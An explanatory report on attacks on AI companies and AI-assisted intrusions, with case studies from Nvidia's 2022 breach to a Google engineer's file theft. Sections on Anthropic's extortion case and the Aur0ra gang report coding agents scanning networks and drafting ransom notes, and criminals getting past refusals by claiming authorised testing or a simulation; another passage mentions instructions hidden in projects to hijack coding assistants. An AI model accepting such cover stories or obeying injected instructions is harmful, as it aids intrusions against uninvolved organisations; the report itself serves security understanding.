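# Attacks on AI companies: the theft of their code, training data, models and credentials

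## What AI companies hold that is worth stealing

AI companies here include the firms that train large AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known), their suppliers, and firms that run models for paying customers. In training, a program works through huge amounts of text and other examples and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. The company then has a finished model, knowledge of how to make models, and the data used in training. If it sells the model, it also has records of what customers typed. Passwords and digital keys protect all of this and are worth money themselves.

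### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training. For the largest models they fill a file of several terabytes, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The file is stored in data centres, on the servers that train the model and run it for customers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that almost half his job went into "protecting that one file".

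According to RAND (2024), an American research institute, a competitor who wants to rebuild a model from scratch needs the computing power, data and methods used to make it, while a thief who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The structure of the weights file may reveal that architecture. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those figures are old, and in March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the industry was getting to models that cost a billion or even ten billion dollars to train.

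A thief can also run a stolen model without its owner's supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the limits on what a model will do are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the thief also would not have the reputation, legal exposure or paying customers that push a legitimate developer towards caution. That makes weights attractive to a state, which has the computers to run them and little reason to fear a lawsuit.

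The same report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One group stole drug research and a proprietary model from an unnamed healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. The article doesn't suggest that any of the stolen models were in the same class as GPT.

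### Algorithmic secrets and source code

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models better or more cheaply. They include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, recipes for improving a finished model with human feedback, and tricks that make a model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such methods together halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs roughly three times the computing power for the same result. Stealing newer methods could remove much of that handicap.

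Some of these secrets are tiny. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". They are also scattered, and many are in source code, the human-readable text of a program. Companies keep source code in a repository, which stores every file along with its full history so that engineers can see who changed what and undo mistakes. A password that someone pasted into the code and deleted a year ago is therefore still in the older versions.

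In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI described a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. The same people said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, and on Slack, a workplace chat program. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the large repository does not contain the model weights. The tangled code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through it.

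Finally, people carry secrets in their heads. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about human channels such as casual conversations and conference talks. They thought that an idea as important as the one behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made every model they trained later far more usable.

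### Why stolen know-how works quickly, and what limits it

Andrew Grotto, a White House cybersecurity official under Presidents Obama and Trump, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that AI innovations are code and that a thief can put them to new uses "pretty rapidly". He contrasted this with the theft of an advanced chip's design, since the thief would still need a factory with specialised equipment to make the chip. A rival developer with its own data centre could copy a stolen training method into its software and start testing it within days.

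A thief needs a data centre to use a stolen model or training recipe, because running a large model takes many specialised chips and training one takes far more. Using a recipe also takes data and skilled engineers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who lacks them may do better to sell it. How far good methods can make up for having fewer chips is disputed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched leading American models on several tests with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Their example concerns clever methods in general, not stolen ones. Amodei thinks DeepSeek spent about what the normal yearly fall in costs would predict. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. If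 those figures are right, stolen methods help most when the thief already has many chips.

Some attackers also steal computing power to get around the shortage. In April 2026, one used an exposed GitHub credential to rent high-performance chips at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE.

Stolen models and methods also lose value over time. Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of model ability falls about fourfold a year. If that holds, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match a year later and about $6 million the year after that. Methods vary more in how long they stay valuable. Some give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find the same method or a better one, and some remain useful for years.

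### Training data, grading rules and customers' conversations

Training data is everything a model learns from. RAND judged it harder to protect than weights, partly because much of it comes from the public web or commercial sellers and was never under the developer's exclusive control. This is true of the bulk text but much less true of the material that developers commission: difficult questions with expert answers, people's comparisons of two replies, and grading rules. A grading rule sets out what earns marks on a task. A person or program uses it to score the model's attempts, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well.

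A rival could train directly on stolen material of this kind. It could also learn from the grading rules which skills the developer is trying to teach next and what the developer counts as a good answer. Data vendors, outside firms that hire the experts and deliver the results, do much of the work, so the material is stored on their systems as well as the developer's. One vendor may serve several competing developers, which is why the spring 2026 breach of the vendor Mercor mattered beyond Mercor.

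Customers' conversations are valuable because people and businesses paste in contracts, medical questions and unreleased code, and a service that keeps a history of chats has to store all of it. A spy might search the stored chats for information about one person or company, and an extortionist can threaten to publish them. Business customers may also upload files and whole datasets, often to smaller companies that run models on their behalf. One of these companies, Fireworks AI, confirmed two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second, the intruders came through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks as a supplier, then announced that the breaches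 had affected some of its customers.

### Credentials and the trade in stolen access

A credential is a password, key or token (here a digital pass, not a word fragment) that lets a person or program into a system. The most important kind in the AI business is the API key. An API, or application programming interface, lets other programs use a model, and the key is a line of text that identifies the account to charge. Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such thefts, says these keys are easy to abuse because providers charge by the amount of text a model processes and many set no limit on it. The owner may notice nothing until the bill arrives at the end of the billing cycle.

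According to Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets But Then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a stranger with an exposed key to Google's Gemini models could access the files the owner had stored through the service and run up thousands of dollars in charges a day. The stranger could also exhaust the owner's quota, which would stop legitimate use.

Stolen keys are easy to sell. Resellers pool them behind a website and sell cheap access to the models, much of it to developers who want a bargain or live where the AI company does not offer its service. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such reseller, Jet Night, which charged about $60 a month for unlimited use when a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. Google's researchers infer from the price gap that the business could be profitable only with stolen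 keys. An attacker who supplied Jet Night used one victim's account to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving a bill of nearly a million dollars. Companies that do not use AI can also be victims. In several cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been disabled in the victim's cloud account.

Buyers take a risk as well, since the reseller sits between them and the model and can read everything they send.

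### Packages, build pipelines and signing keys

Engineers rarely write a program from scratch. They download packages, which are pieces of reusable software, from public registries such as npm for the JavaScript language and PyPI for Python. Most packages depend on others, so one download can bring in dozens by authors the engineer doesn't know, and some packages run code as soon as they are installed. An attacker who takes over one author's account can publish a malicious version of a package that runs on the computer of everyone who installs it. This is the most common form of supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a victim by corrupting software or a service the victim trusts.

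A build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is an automated system that fetches an engineer's finished code from the repository, tests it, packages it and releases it. Because it runs unattended, it needs its own credentials for the repository, the cloud accounts and the registry. These credentials make the pipeline one of the most valuable places in a company for an attacker to break into.

The last step before a company releases a program is often to sign it with a secret key. The user's computer checks the signature against a matching public key, and a changed or forged program fails the check. The signing key contains no knowledge about AI, but it is valuable because people trust the company. Whoever steals it can make malicious software pass as the company's own. For a company like OpenAI, that could give the thief a way into the computers of millions of users.

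Attackers have also found ways to get their packages validly signed without stealing a long-lived key. Some registries accept a short-lived token that the build pipeline obtains for each release, together with a signed statement of how and where the package was built. Techzine reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP stole such tokens from GitHub Actions, a widely used build pipeline, and published packages with valid statements. The statements were valid because the packages did come from the pipeline they named, which the attackers had broken into.

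### Who the thieves are

A rival developer most wants methods and training data, because it can use them in its own products without outsiders noticing. Running another company's stolen model in public would be much harder to hide. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another.

States want the same know-how for economic and military reasons, and they can wait longer for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group, attributed by Google to the Chinese state, that sought proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. States and rivals can also recruit insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing the company's AI secrets.

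Extortionists take whatever they can reach, because they only need the victim to fear its publication. They don't need chips or an understanding of what they have taken. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of Google's findings, describes a company that generates media with AI and lost its source code, prompts, model scripts and credentials in one theft. Resellers of model access want little except working keys, which they often buy from other criminals. SecurityBrief US reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026.

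These attackers have very different resources. RAND sorted them into five classes and matched a level of protection to each. The weakest class is a lone amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million fall in the middle, as do insiders. The strongest is a state that puts a thousand specialists and up to a billion dollars into one operation over several years. Yet the experts surveyed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could reach a company's secrets through exposed credentials, badly configured systems and poisoned software. These are the judgements of some twenty people, not a count of incidents, but they fit the way software companies work.

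### One laptop, one day

Ruta, a hypothetical engineer, writes training software at an AI developer. She signs in each morning with a password and a code from her phone. Her browser then stores a session token so that she doesn't have to sign in again that day, and anyone who copies the token may be able to get in as Ruta without the password or the code. After she fetches her colleagues' latest changes, her laptop holds a full copy of the repository, including its history.

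At ten she asks her coding assistant, an AI program that reads and edits the files in her project, to tidy up a test. The assistant keeps its settings in a file on the laptop, and such files can contain API keys in plain text. Malware that used to target mainly browsers has begun to search for these files, according to SecurityBrief US.

At eleven Ruta installs a small package for drawing charts. Two hours earlier, an attacker poisoned another package it depends on. Nothing unusual appears on the screen, but within seconds a hidden program sends her session token, API keys and repository credentials to the attacker. A company rule against installing package versions less than a few days old would probably have prevented the theft.

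The program stays on the laptop, so the intruder can now open everything Ruta can. After lunch, a colleague explains on Slack why a new training method works. Ruta then opens a batch of questions and grading rules from a data vendor, because the model has been getting full marks for wrong answers. She also reads a few customer conversations to trace a fault that users reported.

At four she submits her change to the repository, and the build pipeline picks it up. The intruder can use her credentials to submit a change too. If the company requires a second engineer to approve each change before the pipeline runs it, that may stop the intruder. Otherwise, the intruder's code runs in the same environment as the credentials used to publish the company's software, and possibly the signing key.

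Before going home, Ruta starts a training run. The model's weights have been on the servers all day. Even the second of the five security levels requires keeping them off laptops, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. But the intruder has a copy of the credential Ruta uses to send instructions to the servers, and can do whatever that credential permits. Most work with a model does not require reading the whole weights file, RAND points out, so a careful company can let Ruta start, stop and test a model without letting her account copy it.

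## AI as the attacker's tool and AI companies as the target

Ruta's intruder wanted what an AI company holds and did not need AI to get it. Much of the news about AI and hacking is instead about criminals who use AI to break into places such as hospitals or factories. An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI is the attacker's tool, whoever the victim is. Headlines and even some official databases mix AI-enabled attacks with attacks on AI companies, although the two have different victims and call for different defences.

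### From phishing messages to whole intrusions

Criminals took up chatbots in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made them popular. They mostly wanted simple malware and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. A chatbot could write a fluent email in a language the criminal didn't speak, but the criminal still had to carry out the break-in.

Two years later that was still largely true. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that attackers in early 2025 used AI mainly to save time on coding and on phishing in several languages. Groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran tried Google's Gemini models for research and programming, but mostly failed to get past the models' safeguards or to use the models for anything new.

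Attackers have handed more of their work to agents, which are programs that let a model issue a command to a computer, read the result and issue the next command. Programmers use agents to write and test software, but attackers can use them to explore other people's networks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in an operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. In a file of standing instructions, the criminal had told the agent that all this was authorised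 security testing.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while it ran. The May 2026 edition described "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google also found an attacker with a tool, probably developed with AI, for exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, but Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

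The clearest advantage AI gives attackers is speed. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris summarises a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker broke into a cloud account, then built and ran a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. An AI agent did the scanning and fixed problems as they came up. Google had not yet seen AI exploit a zero-day against a real target without human help.

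Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combined hacking software made for authorised testing with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. If the agency is right, AI has so far mostly made old attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

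### The Aur0ra gang

Outsiders rarely see how a criminal works with an AI agent, but they could with Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that appeared in spring 2026, because someone in the gang left a server open to the internet. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can charge for unlocking them, and most gangs also steal copies and threaten to publish them. The security company CloudSEK (2026) found that the server held an operator's working directory, with hacking tools, a history of typed commands, stolen credentials, chat logs and the encryption program.

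Another security company, Gambit Security, read 28 chat sessions between the gang and the agent in Cursor, SpaceX's coding assistant. Reuters reviewed part of the logs, which ran from 8 April to 21 May 2026, and its account appears in The Times of Israel's *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*. According to Gambit, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Anthropic's best at the time.

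The gang gave the agent working credentials or an existing connection to each victim's network and did not ask it to find a way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. The hackers may have obtained some of this access by older methods. In one Aur0ra attack described in The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026), the gang flooded employees with email, then phoned them, pretending to be the IT help desk calling to fix the problem.

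Once connected, the agent listed what the stolen account could do and scanned for other machines. It then tried to gain administrator privileges, for example by abusing the service that issues digital certificates on a Windows network. Some requests named the tool to use, while others gave only a goal, such as "Find any working passwords". Most of its commands failed at the first attempt. It revised them and tried again, which sometimes worked, but at other times it could only report what it had tried.

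The agent refused a few times. The hackers usually got past these refusals by starting a new conversation and insisting that the break-in was a simulation. In one log, the model's reasoning included the line "This is a test environment, so it is legal". The model could not check that claim from inside the chat.

Reuters identified six of the victims. One was Christeyns, a Belgian chemical company that makes cleaning and hygiene products. The others were the German garage-door maker Teckentrup, a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing sites, the Louisiana insurer Bayou Title, an Argentine distributor of medicines and an Italian manufacturer. None answered Reuters' questions, so none has confirmed any of its account. Cursor, SpaceX, Anthropic and the gang did not reply either.

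Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether each one ended in stolen data and a ransom demand. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, guessed that the agent "probably" made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster. He based this on his impression of the logs, and nobody has timed the gang with and without the agent.

Victim counts vary by source and by what each source counted. Reuters reported at least seven companies, and Gambit counted ten targets in the attacks that used Cursor. CloudSEK found that the operator had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries by July, with or without AI. At 17 of them, the operator could work inside the victim's systems or had reached the accounts that control the whole network. The public tracker Ransomware.live listed 33 victims for the whole gang, but quoting that figure as a count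 of AI-enabled attacks would overstate the evidence in the logs.

At least some of the attacks made money. CloudSEK used a key it found in the encryption program to open the record of a ransom negotiation, and traced the resulting payment with TRM Labs, which tracks cryptocurrency. CloudSEK has not named the victim who paid, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent took part in that break-in. CloudSEK gives other companies the conventional advice to retire obsolete systems, tighten the settings of the certificate service, and keep backups under separate credentials.

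### How the two kinds of attack differ

Aur0ra's victims, who had no part in making AI, stood to lose business records, personal data and the use of their computers. The gang took no code or models from Anthropic or SpaceX, though both companies may have lost some reputation. When an AI company is the target, it can lose assets such as code and models, and its customers may lose the data they entrusted to it.

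An AI company has two separate jobs, usually done by different teams. One is to notice when a customer misuses its product. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, began work on a classifier (a program that flags conversations resembling that kind of attack), and passed technical clues to partners. These measures all depend on the attacker using Anthropic's service, and Anthropic has no account to ban when a criminal runs an open model on a rented computer.

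The company's other job is to secure its own network by limiting what each credential can access, checking software packages before they reach engineers' laptops, requiring a second person to approve code, and watching for unusually large transfers. A bank or a carmaker would take much the same measures, although neither has model weights to protect.

Statistics rarely separate attacks that use AI from attacks on AI companies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of harm involving AI. It logged the Aur0ra case, under the title *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), because the hackers had used an AI system maliciously. A theft of source code in which AI played no part would fit that rule poorly, even if the code belonged to OpenAI. Another entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), covers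 a whole Google report. It combines credential theft by AI agents and the theft of proprietary AI data into one incident, and attributes both to AI-driven attacks.

Security companies tend to count victims by industry. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against intrusions, found that extortionists had named 572 technology organisations on their leak sites and that criminals had advertised access to 277. Under a headline about China stealing AI, it also attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in the sector to groups linked to China. But the sector includes many firms that don't develop AI, and intruders at those firms may have been after something else.

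Governments often report incidents by severity. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 of them nationally significant. None of these figures measures how often thieves break into AI companies.

### A test with two questions

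The cases differ in whether the attacker uses AI and whether the target is an AI company. Either can be true without the other.

| | An AI company is the target | Another organisation is the target |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is the attacker's tool** | The Hacktron break-in, an AI-assisted intrusion in the second half of 2026 | Aur0ra's attack on Christeyns, spring 2026 |
| **AI is not known to be the tool** | The theft from the French developer Mistral, which began with poisoned packages in spring 2026 | The attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, 2025 |

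The Marks & Spencer case is an ordinary ransomware attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says reports link the attack to DragonForce, a gang known for attacking the software companies use to run many virtual computers at once. Attackers can also reach many victims without AI. In 2025 the Russian group Clop stole data from dozens of organisations through flaws in Oracle's business software, according to UNN's *Russian Clop hackers stole data from dozens of international companies*. The thefts went unnoticed for about three months.

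The lower row is marked "not known" because a victim can usually tell what an intruder took, but not whether the intruder used an AI agent. The evidence of AI use is in the attacker's files or the AI provider's logs. Without the exposed server, Aur0ra's break-ins might have looked like any other gang's.

Some cases fit the test badly. Morris describes a group that hid instructions in software projects so that a victim's own coding assistant would run the attackers' commands. AI carries out part of such an attack, but the victim supplied it. It makes more sense to treat the assistant as a weak point in the victim's systems than as the attacker's tool, because the remedy is to restrict what it can read and run. The healthcare organisation that lost a proprietary model in 2026 also fits badly, because it is not an AI company but its model needed the same protection as an AI company's.

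### What a model's safeguards can and cannot protect

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add classifiers that check conversations. These safeguards act only when someone uses the model, so even perfect safeguards would not slow an intruder who signs in with a stolen credential and copies a company's repositories without using the model. Similarly, protecting model weights, however well, would not have stopped Aur0ra, which used a model through an ordinary product.

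Stealing a model's weights can also make misuse harder to stop. Aur0ra's hackers had to keep restarting conversations and repeating their cover story, and Cursor or Anthropic could have closed their accounts. With a stolen copy of the model, they could have removed its built-in limits, and neither company could have cut them off. How much this would help a criminal depends on how much better the stolen model is than the open models anyone can download.

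Stolen accounts pose a smaller version of the same problem, since any misuse is recorded under the owner's name. But the provider's safeguards still apply, and once someone notices the theft, the provider can cancel the stolen key, which it can't do with a copied weights file.

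## 2022 and 2023: An intruder, a leak and an employee

### Lapsus$ at Nvidia

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, a gang of mostly teenage hackers called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used to train and run AI models. Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February. Within a week, it confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive (2022) that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, and had begun publishing them.

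The gang relied heavily on tricking people. According to WBU's *The 17-year-old Albanian wants 4 million USD*, the jury at the trial of two members saw group chats in which the gang told a hired caller to ring Nvidia's staff help desk and pose as an employee who needed login details. The chats don't show whether the call worked.

The method was typical of Lapsus$. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents, examined dozens of attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes hackers who bought stolen passwords, paid employees for access, and sent people login requests late at night until they approved one. The software flaws they exploited were all known and had fixes available. The board received no evidence that a state was behind Lapsus$. It recommended replacing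 passwords and texted codes with login methods that resist phishing, such as a hardware key that works only on the genuine site. A help desk that resets accounts over the phone also has to check who is calling, or an impostor can get around the better login.

The gang claimed to have a terabyte of Nvidia's data, a figure Nvidia did not confirm. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, the gang published credentials for more than 71,000 employees. Nvidia had fewer than 25,000 employees at the time, so the list must have included former staff or duplicate accounts. The gang also took credit for leaking the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for sharpening video-game images with AI.

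The gang's demands suggest that it had little interest in AI. It wanted Nvidia to remove a limit that made its gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency, and to publish the source code of its drivers, the programs that let a computer use the cards. Nvidia refused. Before making these demands, the gang had complained that Nvidia had retaliated by encrypting the gang's copy of the data. In messages quoted by Security Affairs, the gang said that it had to enrol its own machine in Nvidia's device-management system to use the company's network, which gave Nvidia access to the machine, but that it had a backup of the data. Nvidia's statement did not mention any of this.

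The leak also put other people's computers at risk because it included two of the certificates Nvidia used to sign its software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, and researchers soon found malware signed with one of them, as HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported.

British police had arrested the two teenagers in January 2022, a month before the Nvidia attack, and released them under investigation. In August 2023 a London jury found that both had taken part in the gang's hacking. Doctors had judged Arion Kurtaj, 18, unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts. BBC News' *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order* reports that he will stay in a secure hospital unless doctors decide he is no longer a danger. The other teenager, who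 was 17, received an 18-month youth rehabilitation order.

### A fake package in PyTorch

PyTorch is free software for building AI models. Meta developed it in 2016 and the Linux Foundation now runs it, according to SC Media. It is an obvious target for a supply-chain attack because researchers and companies across the industry use it. Besides its stable releases, the project publishes a nightly build, an experimental version made from the latest code for people who want new features early.

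In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly build depended on a smaller package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept that package on its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI, the public registry, so someone else was able to upload a malicious package there under the same name. PyTorch explained on 31 December that when developers installed the nightly build, the installer found both packages and installed the one from PyPI.

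This technique is called dependency confusion. The attacker only needs to learn the name of a package that a project keeps on its own site and register that name publicly before the project does. The attack does not require stealing a password or altering the victim's software.

The fake package contained a program that collected the user's login keys for other machines and environment variables, settings where programmers often keep passwords and API keys. It also took up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, but it skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, which made models too large for it to steal. It sent the data out disguised as DNS queries, the routine requests a computer makes to look up a website's address.

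PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of Friday 30 December and told anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux since Christmas Day to remove it. Users of the stable version were safe. The security company Wiz warned in *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* that everyone who had downloaded the nightly build in those five days had infected their machine. According to PyTorch, however, the program ran only when a developer's code explicitly loaded the fake package, which PyTorch did not do by default.

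The package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Wiz pointed out that nobody had verified this, and advised affected users to cancel any keys stored on their machines. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Registering the original name earlier would have prevented the attack. In 2026, poisoned packages reached OpenAI and Mistral.

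### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights. Meta wanted researchers to study the models without making them available to everyone, so it asked people to apply through a form. Approved applicants could download the weights under a licence that prohibited commercial use.

About a week later, a user of the web forum 4chan posted a link for downloading the weights through BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another's computers. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, saying it would save the company bandwidth. Nobody has publicly identified the person who first shared the files. It was most likely someone with approved access, or someone who had received a copy from such a person. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta.

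Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended the process and continued to give researchers access. It also sent takedown requests to websites that offered the weights or tools for downloading them. The requests had little effect because BitTorrent has no central copy to delete. By 10 March a programmer had published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

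After the leak, Meta could no longer control who used the models or for what. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse before releasing LLaMA. The next month Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. A competitor that had been afraid to build a product on the leaked weights could now legally use a better model.

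Meta had sent out the files itself, so stronger passwords or safer software would not have prevented the leak. A hidden mark in each recipient's copy might have shown who leaked it and made recipients more careful. Meta could have kept control of the weights only by keeping them on its own servers and letting researchers use the models from there, but researchers would then have had less freedom to examine or retrain the models.

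### The break-in at OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The public learned of it in July 2024, when The New York Times reported the account of two people familiar with the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the article, under the title *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The article does not explain how the hacker got in.

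The two people said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, which would mean the hacker did not get any weights. But the stolen details concerned the design of OpenAI's technology, and engineers discussing their work may explain things that are hard to learn from code, such as why a method works or which attempts failed. Nobody has published what the discussions contained, so outsiders can't judge their value.

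OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not stolen any information about customers or partners. American data breach laws mostly cover personal data, so a company would not normally have to report the theft of an idea about how to train a model. The executives did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security.

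OpenAI reached that belief itself and did not give law enforcement a chance to check it. A private individual can also sell what they have stolen. Nvidia, by contrast, had notified law enforcement shortly after discovering its break-in a year earlier.

Some OpenAI employees worried that China could do the same. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm. He sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, and he and the company disagree about why.

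In a podcast interview summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said he had first shared the memo with colleagues and a few of the company's leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to the board. He said the human resources department then gave him an official warning and called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. In *OpenAI #8*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

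OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. He told the podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. According to NDTV, he also said OpenAI told him explicitly when it fired him that the security memo was a major reason. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

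The two accounts also differ on timing. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the forum break-in and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner said the incident happened while he worked there, after he had written the memo. The Times treated the two incidents as one. If that is correct, one side has the order wrong. Otherwise, Aschenbrenner was describing a later incident that OpenAI had not made public.

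OpenAI competed for researchers from all over the world, and federal and California law barred it from excluding people because of their nationality. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them. Limiting what each employee could read would have reduced those risks without excluding anyone, but would have made it harder for researchers to learn from one another's work.

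### Linwei Ding's thousand files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His work on the data centres where the company trains its largest models gave him access to confidential details of how they operated. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

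The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and of its systems built on graphics chips. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines. All of this was knowledge of how to build and run the computers that train models, not the models themselves. A rival can't easily learn it by studying Google's products.

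Prosecutors said in the original indictment, in March 2024, that Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. This helped him avoid immediate detection. A security program that looks for known confidential files may not recognise the same text in a new document. Uploading to Google's own cloud service may also have helped, since this probably looked normal on Google's network.

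Soon after the uploads began, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer. He travelled to China in late 2022 and joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office.

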